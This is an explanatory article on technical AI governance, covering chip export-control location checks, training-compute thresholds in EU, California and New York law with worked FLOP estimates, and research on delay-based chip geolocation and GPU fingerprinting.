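# Technical Work in AI Governance: Chip Security, Model Evaluation and Other Tasks That Need Engineers

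## What technical work in AI governance is

Technical work in AI governance is the engineering, science and mathematics that rules about artificial intelligence depend on. It includes locating exported computer chips, testing AI models for dangerous abilities, protecting trained models from theft, and writing the technical standards that laws refer to. People do this work in government agencies, think tanks, audit organisations and AI companies. Much of it exists because legislators can agree on an aim well before anyone can check who is complying.

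Take one rule as an example. The United States restricts exports of the processors that developers use to build advanced AI, and it licenses some sales to approved buyers in approved places. The rule that follows is easy to write down: these chips must stay where the licence says. Before an official can apply it to a particular rack of processors in, say, Malaysia, several things have to exist:

- a measurement that bears on where the chips are;
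- a device, or a person, to take it;
- a party whom the official trusts to read the result;
- an estimate of how a cheat would respond, and at what cost;
- a procedure for the cases in which the check fails.

Congress is close to writing this rule into law. Eastland reported in early December 2026, in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*, that Senator Tim Scott had given the last approval needed to attach the Chip Security Act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package, and the final text was not public. An earlier proposal, Huizenga's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, which the Michigan congressman offered in June, covers all five items on the list and shows how the rule might work.

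The amendment accepts several kinds of evidence. Inspectors may audit or count the chips at the approved site, and a count shows that the chips were there on the day of the visit. A company headquartered in the United States may periodically confirm that it can account for all of its chips, provided that it keeps continuous control of them, but this shows that its records balance, not where the chips are. A trusted server at a known location may time a chip's replies, which gives the chip's maximum distance from the server at that moment. An official who wants to know whether a chip stayed at the site has to extrapolate from any of this evidence.

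The choice of measurement largely determines what kind of device is needed. Counting chips requires an inspector, a list, and serial numbers that nobody can copy onto another board. Timing requires software on the chip that the owner cannot rewrite, and somebody to run the server. Nvidia and other companies in an industry group used to call chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. At the end of November, however, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud customers outside the United States to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which, Eastland writes, can track the location of processors for US government audits. This provides a device quickly, but it leaves the seller of the chips in charge of running it, and an official may prefer that somebody else take the readings.

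Huizenga's text would require the Commerce Department to estimate the cost of tampering with or circumventing each method at scale. Scale matters because someone who can defeat the check on one chip in a laboratory may be unable to do so on ten thousand. Some evasions don't require a laboratory. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a short critique by a writer who disclaims any legal experience, points out that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a site has time to move whatever it wants to hide. If the rule requires chips to be present, the owner would presumably bring them back for the day of the audit. The objection looks logically sound to me.

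A failed location check proves little by itself, because the chip may have been smuggled or a technician may have unplugged it for repair. The amendment would give the owner a reasonable time to verify or fix the mechanism, after which Commerce could require a report to its export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Evidence of tampering would also count as a failure. Under the June amendment, the final regulation "may include" this reporting duty, whereas it "includes" the duty in the version that a House committee passed in March, which Rehman quotes. If Commerce left the duty out, BIS, the one office able to act on a failure, might never hear of it, even if the location check worked perfectly.

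The amendment would also set the requirement before the mechanisms for meeting it have been chosen. Commerce would have 210 days after enactment to report which mechanisms it plans to propose, and a year to require them. The amendment would not direct Commerce to require physical changes to the hardware for location checks, or a remote kill switch. Engineers would have to find a mechanism that works within those limits and that deadline.

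### Definition and scope

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2025) defines the field as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI". "Technical" here refers to the physical sciences, mathematics, engineering and related fields. "AI governance" means the processes and structures through which people make, implement and enforce decisions about AI.

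They give three uses for such work. It can identify where action is needed. For example, someone who follows progress in AI video generation can warn of convincing deepfakes and make the case for a response. It can inform a choice between rules, such as registration and disclosure, when the better option depends on technical detail. It can also enhance the options by making rules easier to enforce or comply with. For example, a more reliable way of testing a model from outside makes third-party audits more useful. In the chip example, the estimate of tampering costs informs a choice, and the location check enhances the options.

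The survey sorts its open problems by capacity and target. *Capacities* are things people need to be able to do to govern AI. *Targets* are the parts of an AI system or its supply chain that those capacities apply to: data, compute (the computing power that trains or runs a model), models and algorithms, and deployment.

| Capacity | What it means | An example |
|---|---|---|
| Assessment | Evaluating AI systems, including their effects on society | Testing a model for dangerous capabilities |
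| Access | Letting outsiders interact with systems and obtain data at an acceptable cost to privacy | Letting an auditor examine a model without being able to copy it |
| Verification | Checking claims about how developers built a system and how it behaves | Confirming the location of a chip |
| Security | Protecting the components of a system from theft, tampering and unauthorised use | Preventing the theft of a model |
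| Operationalisation | Turning principles and legal requirements into concrete procedures and standards | Choosing which technical property should trigger a legal duty |
| Ecosystem monitoring | Studying how AI development, its uses and its effects are changing | Keeping accounts of likely threats up to date |

Assessment, access, verification and security each pair with every target, which makes sixteen combinations, while operationalisation and ecosystem monitoring cut across all the targets. Assessment and verification need different tools. Finding out what data a developer used to train a model is assessment, whereas confirming or refuting a claim that a particular dataset produced a particular model is verification. Similarly, finding out where a chip is counts as assessment, and checking whether it is in the building named on its licence counts as verification. The narrower question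 is usually easier to answer.

Later taxonomies concentrate on particular mechanisms. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) sorts 20 hardware mechanisms by whether they monitor the use of compute, verify a claim about it or enforce a limit on it. *Beyond Training* (2026) covers models already in use, and rates measures such as output filters, caps on each customer's usage and off-switches as "deployable". That rating means that a commercial component is in production, not that the whole governance mechanism is ready, and the distinction applies well beyond that paper. For example, a provider can already cap a customer's usage, but a regulator would also need to know whether an outsider could confirm that the cap was in force on a given day.

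Reuel and colleagues leave out work that directly makes AI systems safer or more capable, except where it supports governance. By this definition, training a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon is safety research, while a test that lets a regulator check the refusals is technical governance. They also leave out governments' own use of AI. They do not claim that every tool in their catalogue is feasible, and they warn that some would serve bad purposes as well as good ones. Hardware that reveals a secret training project, for example, could also let a state spy on people who use the same chips legitimately. Some of the aims also conflict, since wide access for researchers can weaken security.

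An older, looser description from 2022 covers technical work that mainly boosts governance interventions, meaning norms, regulations, laws and international agreements that promote good outcomes from AI. It focused mostly on large-scale risks and included forecasting, advising policymakers, and funding or managing other people's engineering. The survey gives more room to everyday legal problems such as copyright in training data. The older description also requires that the interventions promote good outcomes, whereas Reuel and colleagues avoid taking a position on whether the proposals they discuss are desirable. A chip tracker that helped a government enforce an unjust law would therefore fit their description more easily than the older one.

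### Engineers, lawyers and diplomats

Some tasks clearly need engineers. A location check is worthless if another device can impersonate the chip, and Reuel and colleagues list hard-to-fake chip identities among the unsolved problems, one that legislation can't solve. Lawyers have to settle which countries the rule covers. Huizenga's text defines a "destination of concern" as any country under a US arms embargo, plus any other that the Secretary of Commerce determines, and no measurement could show that definition to be right or wrong. Other work falls to diplomats. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* describes the Match Act, a companion bill on chipmaking machines, as a way to press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies build those machines, to restrict sales to China.

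Deciding which chips to restrict takes both lawyers and engineers. The United States first set a performance threshold in October 2022 and restricted chips above it. *Technical governance*, a career guide from 80,000 Hours, recounts that within months Nvidia was selling Chinese customers the A800, a chip with the same underlying design as a restricted one but with one specification altered just enough to fall below the threshold. The A800 could still perform complex AI tasks, and it sold very well in China until the government revised the controls in October 2023. Lawyers can write a threshold that a court will apply, but engineers are needed to work out how speed, memory and the connections between chips combine to make a processor useful for AI, and which of these a manufacturer could reduce without making the chip much less useful to the buyer.

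Rules about how companies manage AI have the same gap. *Governance-as-Code* (2026) observes that two widely cited frameworks, one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and one from the International Organization for Standardization, specify what an organisation should do but deliberately leave the technical means open. This lets one framework suit many companies, but it also means that two auditors could apply it to the same company and test different things.

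### Basic concepts

The AI models these rules address are very large mathematical functions. A model's behaviour depends on its *weights*, which can number in the hundreds of billions. *Training* sets the weights by repeatedly running the model on examples, measuring how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the error. *Running* the model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished weights to turn an input into an output. Anyone who obtains a copy of the weights can run the model without having paid to train it.

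Both jobs run on *AI chips*, data-centre processors that carry out huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel. Most are graphics processing units, or GPUs, which were originally designed for video games. Computing work is counted in *FLOP*, or floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A US executive order of 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. A chip that sustained 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips would need about 116 days, with no time lost to coordination.

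Several later instruments rely on *digital signatures*. A device that signs messages has two keys, which are long, mathematically linked numbers. The device keeps one secret, and its manufacturer publishes the other. To sign a message, the device computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint that changes if anything in the message changes, and combines it with the secret key. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the message, but forging a matching signature without the secret key is infeasible. A cheater could still record an old reply and resend it, so the *verifier*, the party checking compliance, includes a new random number in each request, which the device must sign along with its reply.

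*Attestation* is a device's statement of what it is and what it is running, signed with a secret key inside the device. The verifier checks the signature with the public key and compares the statement with what the rule requires. This works only if the key stays secret, since a cheat who extracts it can sign any statement from anywhere. Lawyers also use the word for a company's formal assurances, which is what "attestations" means in Huizenga's text.

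An *evaluation* is a structured test of what an AI model can do or tends to do. A positive result is fairly easy to interpret, because a model that breaks into a test computer has shown that it can. A negative result is harder to interpret because, as Reuel and colleagues explain, the model may lack the ability or the test may have failed to bring it out, and even the phrasing of a question can change the result. *Position* (2026) goes further, arguing that behavioural tests cannot verify the safety claims that governance now demands.

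### The main public bodies

- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government's technology department, tests advanced AI models and researches their risks.
- The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which sits within NIST, tests models and works with companies on standards and measurement.
- The EU AI Office, within the European Commission, oversees the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, including the duty to evaluate those that pose systemic risk.
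- BIS, in the US Commerce Department, administers and enforces export controls, including those on AI chips.

BIS would enforce the rule about chips staying where they are, and a recent case shows how enforcement works without a routine check. According to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Commerce agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data-centre company and large Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. The case passed to the Justice Department in late 2025. Commerce did not add Megaspeed to its Entity List, which restricts what American suppliers may sell to listed foreign companies, until 23 November 2026.

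## Measuring training compute against a legal threshold

A law on advanced AI has to define which models it covers. Legislators in the European Union, California and New York have all done this with training compute, the total FLOP used to train a model. Compute is attractive largely because developers reserve their chips well ahead and so know roughly how much a model will take before they train it, whereas nobody can test a model's abilities until it exists. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists other advantages: large training runs are hard to hide because they need buildings and a lot of electricity, and governments can restrict access to the chips. The European Commission, in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), adds that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which companies can estimate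 fairly easily.

### The thresholds in law

| Law | Training compute above | Consequence | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, as the Commission interprets it | 10²³ FLOP, if the model generates language, or images or video from text | The model probably counts as general-purpose. Its provider owes documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of the training data | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |
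| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10²⁵ FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and secure it | As above |
| California, SB 53 | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | The model is a "frontier model". Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have heavier duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations | Similar to California | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |

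The AI Act itself contains only the higher of the two European figures. The European Commission's *Article 51*, the consolidated text as of July 2026, still includes that figure and requires the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art. The 10²³ figure comes from the guidelines, which do not bind companies but on which the Commission bases its enforcement. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the drafts, the Commission first proposed 10²². It raised the threshold after deciding that the smaller models in its sample, which universities and non-profits had trained purely for research, did not represent the models the Act was meant to cover.

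California's figure includes the original training run and later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes the accompanying revenue test. New York began with a different definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version, much closer to California's law, on 27 March 2026, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) recounts. The amendment's compute clause, which the New York State Senate publishes, matches California's. Both states also count integer operations, so a developer cannot avoid the threshold by training in integer arithmetic.

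The EU's threshold is one-tenth of that in the two states, so a model trained with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but is not a frontier model in either state.

### Two ways to count

One method starts from the model. A model's *parameters* are mostly its weights, and a *token* is a short piece of text, often part of a word. Running the model on one token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working back through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about four more. Total compute C is therefore about six times the number of parameters P times the number of training tokens D:

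C ≈ 6 × P × D

A model with 200 billion parameters, trained on 10 trillion tokens, takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

D counts every token the model processes, including repeats. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times over, so D is about 10 trillion. A smaller model can also use more compute than a larger one. In the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below 10²³ FLOP, while one with 600 million parameters exceeds it because its developer used eleven times as much data. The formula also assumes that every parameter acts on every token. Many large models now use only some of their parameters for each token, and for these P should be the number in use. If our 200-billion-parameter model used 20 billion per token, the answer would fall to 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

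The other method starts from the hardware. It multiplies the number of chips N by the length of the run in seconds L, each chip's peak speed H, and utilisation U, the share of that peak that the chips actually achieve:

C = N × L × H × U

Chips never run at their peak for long, because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. Suppose the developer trained the same model for 40 days (3,456,000 seconds) on 10,000 chips, each with a peak of 10¹⁵ operations per second (roughly an Nvidia H100), at 35% utilisation. The product is again about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations.

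If the developer assumes 28% utilisation instead, the product is 9.7 × 10²⁴, just under the European threshold. It reaches the threshold at about 28.9%. Whether the company has to notify the Commission would therefore depend on one assumption, which an outsider can rarely check.

The Commission's tolerance allows estimates on both sides of the threshold. Providers may use any method, so long as they judge the estimate accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. Since 1.2 × 10²⁵ and 9.7 × 10²⁴ are each within 30% of the other, both would be acceptable estimates of the same run. A company that knows its parameter and token counts would have trouble defending the lower figure, since the first method doesn't involve utilisation. But before training starts, when the Commission wants the estimate, the company can only forecast utilisation.

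Other entries in the hardware formula can cause larger errors. Manufacturers quote a different peak speed for each level of numerical precision, and a chip like the H100 is about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Using the wrong peak with the right utilisation therefore doubles or halves the answer. Developers also often save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. The Commission lets them leave out this repeated work, which can increase the number of operations the chips perform by up to a third. An accurate log of the chips' activity could therefore show 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations for a run whose legal count is 1.2 × 10²⁵.

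### What goes into the total

The formulas give the compute used in a single run, but developers now make a model in several stages. The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, especially compute that directly updates its parameters. The rule is harder to apply when the model produces its own training material.

In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. California and New York include reinforcement learning by name in their definitions. The Commission's lists of what to include and exclude don't mention it, although providers may leave out the compute used to train separate scoring models. Compute for the parameter updates clearly counts under the general rule. Compute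 for generating the attempts probably counts too, since they resemble synthetic data (training text written by a model), for which the Commission has a rule.

Under that rule, providers count the compute used to generate private synthetic data, including any data they discard. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts. Discarded data can account for most of the total. Generating a trillion tokens with the 200-billion-parameter model takes about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, at two operations per parameter per token. Training on the best tenth takes another 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. About 70% of the combined compute is used to generate the discarded text.

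Publicly accessible synthetic data is exempt, because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. A company close to the threshold could apparently exploit this exemption by publishing the data it had generated to lower its count.

*Distillation* is training a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The Commission does not count the teacher's training compute towards the student's total. Suppose the 200-billion-parameter model generates 5 trillion tokens of private text, and a developer trains a 30-billion-parameter student on them. Generating the text takes 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP and training the student takes 9 × 10²³, so the student's total is 2.9 × 10²⁴, well below the threshold. Including the teacher's training would raise it to about 1.5 × 10²⁵. The count is less clear when a company distils its own model, because the Commission treats a provider's later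 development of a model as part of the same model, and admits that distillation blurs where one model ends and another begins.

The first version of New York's RAISE Act covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The March amendment replaced that definition, and MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final scope follows California's.

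The European total excludes failed and exploratory runs if they contribute only what people learned from them. A developer could use 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on trial runs, delete the results and count none of it. But if the developer starts the final run from a trial's weights, or averages them into the finished model, the trial's compute counts. Evaluations are also exempt, which is sensible because otherwise testing for danger would move a company closer to the threshold.

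When another firm modifies a model, the Commission generally treats that firm as the provider of a new model only if the modification takes more than a third as much compute as the original training. For the model in the worked example, a third is 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A firm that cannot determine or estimate the original figure uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. The Commission chose a fraction because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. California considered a fixed number in SB 1047, a bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. The California State Assembly's analysis of the bill gives a threshold of 3 × 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning a model the bill already covered.

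The one-third rule leaves a gap. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and another trains it further with 2.9 × 10²⁴. The total of 1.19 × 10²⁵ is above the threshold, but the first company's share is below it, and the second company used less than a third of the first company's compute. Neither company seems to have to notify the Commission, though the Commission could still designate the model on its own initiative.

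None of these laws counts the compute a model uses after deployment. The AI Act's recital on the subject refers to activities before deployment, while the California and New York laws list only training and modification. Many current models can improve an answer by working longer, and a model that writes 100,000 tokens of reasoning uses a hundred times as much compute as one that writes 1,000. Two models with the same legal count can therefore differ a good deal in what they can do for a user who is willing to pay for more compute.

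### Who can check the figure

Developers mostly check their own training compute against the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* examined the EU Act, the revoked US executive order and Britain's voluntary scheme, and found no independent technical means of verifying reported compute in any of them. In the EU, a provider that expects to pass 10²⁵ floating-point operations must notify the Commission within two weeks, giving the figure to two significant digits and explaining how it was estimated. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute but doesn't have to report it. The Commission is therefore least likely to see the estimates that are slightly too low, which most need checking. It can fine a provider that should have notified it, but it must first suspect that the provider's estimate was wrong or that the provider withheld it.

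National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* advises developers to record their computing assumptions in a memorandum, which would at least give an investigator specific assumptions to dispute. Illinois will require independent audits of safety compliance from the start of 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, but an auditor can check safety practices without recalculating compute.

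Cloud companies' billing records show which chips a customer rented and for how long, so an investigator could fill in three of the four terms in the hardware formula. Power and network data can help estimate the fourth, utilisation. Billing records do not cover developers that own their chips, and they do not link the accounts of a customer that uses several clouds. Counters built into the chips and checks on declared workloads could one day help.

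Outsiders can estimate training compute well when a developer publishes the model's parameter count and the number of training tokens. Meta disclosed that its Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying these two numbers together and then by six gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards* reports that the Austrian regulator RTR arrived at the same figure.

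For closed models, an outsider has to guess at several inputs, and the errors multiply. In the worked example, if an analyst knows only that the developer used between 7,000 and 14,000 chips for 30 to 50 days at 25% to 45% utilisation, the estimate runs from 4.5 × 10²⁴ to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is a sixfold range, and it spans the European threshold. Even at the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, the research organisation Epoch AI identified at least 201 models above it but left another 126 as possible cases, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Reliable public estimates are lacking for the closed models released in 2026, the ones regulators would most like to know about.

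### Does compute track risk?

Even a perfect compute count might not show how dangerous a model is. Digital Magazin makes the usual objection that an efficient design can produce more dangerous abilities with less compute than a wasteful model just over the threshold. The distilled student above shows how this could happen, since it may keep much of its teacher's ability at a quarter of the legal count. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may also pose significant catastrophic risk in future. The Commission itself calls compute "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

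A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as training compute grows. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, training compute for the most advanced models doubles about every six months. At that rate, it grows tenfold in 20 months. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to spare local firms, and that experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio supported a revision. In April 2026, Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ within months and that the Commission had not committed to an update. Erben and colleagues, whom *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites, recommend a threshold of 10²⁶ with periodic reviews. That would spare many unremarkable models,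 but it would not address small dangerous ones, and it would exempt dangerous models between the old and new thresholds from scrutiny.

Defenders of compute thresholds reply that the number is only a first filter for choosing which models to examine more closely. The European system largely works this way. A provider above 10²⁵ can use benchmark results, or forecasts of them, to argue that its model does not match the most advanced ones, but it bears the burden of proof and its duties continue while the Commission decides. Its safety measures are not grounds for exemption. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. But this system creates more work for the Commission as the frontier advances. Because the Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, more companies pass 10²⁵ with a good case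 for exemption, and the Commission must give reasons for each decision.

The reply is weaker for the American laws, which make the number part of the definition. Under California's and New York's definitions, a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is not a frontier model, whatever tests show it can do. Supporters of SB 53 would answer that this was deliberate. A statement in the California Legislature's analysis of what appears to be an earlier draft defends the threshold as a way to reach only well-resourced companies, which spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. The threshold is a reasonable way to identify companies that can afford to comply, but it is weaker evidence of which models are dangerous.

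## Checking where exported chips are

Outsiders can rarely check the training compute that developers report, but they have a better chance of checking where a chip is. No signal travels faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a server limits how far away it can be, regardless of its owner's records. A chip that answers a server in Singapore within five milliseconds, for example, cannot be in Shanghai.

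GPS is an unreliable way to check where a chip is, because the signals may not reach inside a data centre and the chip's owner can fake them. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, cites researchers who built such an attack for about $200. A chip that uses GPS works out its own position and reports it, so the owner only has to feed it false signals. Internet addresses and nearby wifi networks are also easy to fake. The report favours timing how quickly the chip responds to a server, because the server takes the measurement and is outside the owner's control.

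### Timing a chip's reply

Delay-based location verification has five steps:

1. *Registration.* Before the sale, the manufacturer stores a secret key in the chip. A registry records the matching public key, the serial number, the buyer and the approved site.
2. *Challenge.* A *landmark server*, which is a trusted server at a known place, sends the chip a new random number and notes the time.
3. *Reply.* The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature.
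4. *Timing.* The server notes when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
5. *Distance.* The server converts the round-trip time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

The signal covers the distance twice, so:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels about 300,000 km per second in a vacuum and about 200,000 km per second in optical fibre. If the reply arrives 12 milliseconds after the signal is sent, the chip is at most 300,000 × 0.012 ÷ 2 = 1,800 km away, or 1,200 km if the signal went through fibre all the way. Nobody can get around the 1,800 km limit, but a cheat could use a radio link to reply in time from more than 1,200 km away, since radio waves travel through air almost as fast as light in a vacuum.

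Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the approved site is just across the border in Malaysia. Hainan, China's southern island province, is a little under 2,000 km from Singapore, so a 12 ms reply rules out Hainan and the Chinese mainland even at the higher speed. But the circle also includes Bangkok and Jakarta, so the reply does not show that the chip is in Malaysia, let alone in the building named on the licence. Timings from several servers narrow the area, since the chip must be where all the circles overlap.

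For export controls, it may be enough to show that a chip is not in China, which IAPS treats as an easier problem than finding a chip that could be anywhere. How close the server has to be to the chip depends on the geography. Qingdao, on the Chinese coast, is about 600 km from Seoul, so a server in Seoul would have to receive the chip's reply within 4 ms to rule out Qingdao, assuming signals travel at the speed of light.

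A slow reply proves little about where a chip is, because the owner can delay the reply or send it by a roundabout route. A chip in China can therefore appear to be much farther from a server than it is. If officials looked only for chips that replied quickly to servers near China, smugglers could avoid detection by adding delay. The owner should instead have to show that the chip is near its approved site, by having it reply quickly enough to a server there.

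Chips that are where their owners say they are will sometimes fail such a test, because internet traffic seldom takes the shortest route. In an example from IAPS, a message from Moscow to New York, about 7,500 km away, could travel 11,050 km by way of Stockholm, Munich and Helsinki. After experimenting with real timings, IAPS expected that chips fairly close to a server would often, perhaps more than half the time, reply too slowly to prove they were close.

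The server operator could allow for indirect routes, but any allowance also helps a cheat. Suppose honest chips 600 km away usually take 12 ms to reply, and the operator accepts 12 ms as evidence that a chip is within 600 km. A cheat with access to *dark fibre*, spare cable that carries nobody else's traffic, might be able to reply in 12 ms from almost 1,200 km away. Building more servers close to the approved sites is safer but costs more.

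### Tests on real hardware

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) mentions a successful but "rudimentary" prototype of delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100 chips, without giving figures for its accuracy. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) give accuracy figures for a version that needs no help from the manufacturer. They rented GPUs from cloud providers and checked whether each machine could be where its provider claimed.

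In one test, the researchers measured round-trip times between 30 landmarks and a machine that was supposed to be in Sofia. The shortest round trip, about 32 ms, placed the machine within 3,168 km of one landmark, an area roughly three times the size of Europe. They then checked 11 false locations against the measurements. By their count, the timings ruled out nine, including Tokyo and New York, and were consistent with Sofia. Their table lists only ten false locations, and only Reykjavik passed. They ruled out Reykjavik using evidence about the machine's internet connection, but such evidence is easier to fake than a fast reply.

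A second test used RIPE Atlas, a public network of measurement probes with registered positions, to locate a rented Nvidia B200. The nearest probe got a reply in 0.79 ms, which put the machine within 79 km of it. Together, 168 probes placed the machine within 44 km of its claimed data centre and ruled out all 11 false locations. With an older V100 chip, whose nearest probe was farther away, the result was accurate to within 270 km and again ruled out all 11.

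The improvement came mostly from having more and closer landmarks. This is encouraging for governments, since they can decide where to put servers. But the tests are weaker evidence about smuggling, because as far as anyone knows the providers were not trying to deceive the researchers.

A dishonest provider could use a relay, a cooperative machine at the approved site that answers the server promptly while the real GPU works elsewhere. To counter this, Alpay and Alpay measure small timing differences inside the GPU, which form a fingerprint that a substitute should not be able to reproduce. In the B200 test, however, the timed reply came from a network port on the host machine, not from the GPU. A provider that answered from the port in one country and ran the fingerprint on a GPU in another would therefore seem to pass both checks. As long as nobody has copied the key, the key-based method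 avoids this problem because the chip signs the reply that the server times.

### Recognising a chip without its key

Someone with the right laboratory equipment might extract a chip's key, put the key in a decoy at the approved site and ship the chip to China. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel (2026) propose replacing the key with a physical fingerprint.

The method makes a GPU's many processing units race each other. The program runs one thread on each unit, and the threads compete to add 1 to a shared counter over many rounds. Each thread records the number it finds there, so the results show the order in which the units arrived. That order depends partly on tiny manufacturing differences between chips. The server sends a *seed*, a number that determines which threads compete and how long each waits before starting. A new seed produces a new fingerprint,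 so the owner cannot replay an old answer.

Tee and Happel rented 24 Nvidia H200s and ran the program on each one ten times per seed, using two seeds, for 480 runs in all. They treated eight of every ten runs as the registration record and tried to match the other two to the right chip. From a single run, they identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, compared with about 4% for guessing. Using the better match from a pair of runs, they identified every chip, with a 95% confidence interval of 98.5% to 100%.

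Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which makes measuring distance difficult because a 1% variation in the running time is 29 ms, long enough for a signal to travel 2,900 km through fibre and back. That is farther than from Singapore to Hong Kong. If the server allows for that much variation, a smuggler can move the chip and hide the extra travel time within the allowance. Tee and Happel recognise this danger, and add that a cheat might speed up the calculation by overclocking the chip or improving the program. A server could time a short message separately and request the fingerprint afterwards, but then a decoy could answer the short message and relay the fingerprint from the real chip.

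Registration would also be slow, because the server can use each seed only once and the manufacturer has to record all the answers before selling the chip. One check a day for five years would need 1,825 seeds, and at eight runs per seed, recording the answers would occupy each chip for nearly 12 hours. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether fingerprints survive transport, temperature changes and years of use, or whether someone cheating could simulate a chip well enough to predict its answers. For now, fingerprinting is better suited to confirming which chip an inspector has found than to measuring how far away a chip is.

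### Silent chips and false landmarks

Even a perfect timing system only works on a chip that is switched on and connected to a network. A chip in a crate or warehouse cannot respond, so smugglers can divert it before anyone installs it. A registry would help by setting a deadline for each exported chip's first response, after which officials would treat a missing response as a reason to investigate.

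Chips also stop responding for innocent reasons. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, where staff replaced about 0.45% of them each year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would lose about 45 a year to ordinary faults. An official would have good reason to ask questions if 500 disappeared, but might not notice a smuggler who gradually took a few dozen.

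The landmarks may be wrong or compromised. In the B200 test, one of the 169 RIPE Atlas probes that responded reported a reply impossibly fast for its registered position, presumably because the registration was wrong. Alpay and Alpay discarded it because it disagreed with the rest. A smuggler could deliberately create the same error by setting up a server in Shenzhen and registering it in Malaysia. Chips in Shenzhen would then reply to it fast enough to seem to be in Malaysia. Avellar and Grunewald warn that an adversary who controls even one landmark may be able to falsify the measurements. Comparing many landmarks makes this harder, unless one organisation runs them all and the adversary gets into its systems.

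Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware (the built-in software that runs a chip's basic functions) would cost less than $1 million to develop, and a network of landmarks would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. They take these figures from the 2024 IAPS report, although its summary gives a much lower total of under $1 million to set up and run a system for several years. The estimates probably differ because they assume different numbers of servers. Even $12.5 million a year is small compared with the roughly $510 million of equipment that prosecutors in a single case allege smugglers diverted within weeks.

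### Inspecting chips in person and by video

That case concerns Super Micro, an American company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three men affiliated with the company, one of them an executive, with conspiring to smuggle servers to China. Exame's *Nvidia exige rastreamento de chips para novos parceiros no Sudeste Asiático* (2026) reports allegations that an intermediary in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, and that equipment worth about $510 million went on to China in unmarked boxes between late April and mid-May 2025. No court has yet established the allegations.

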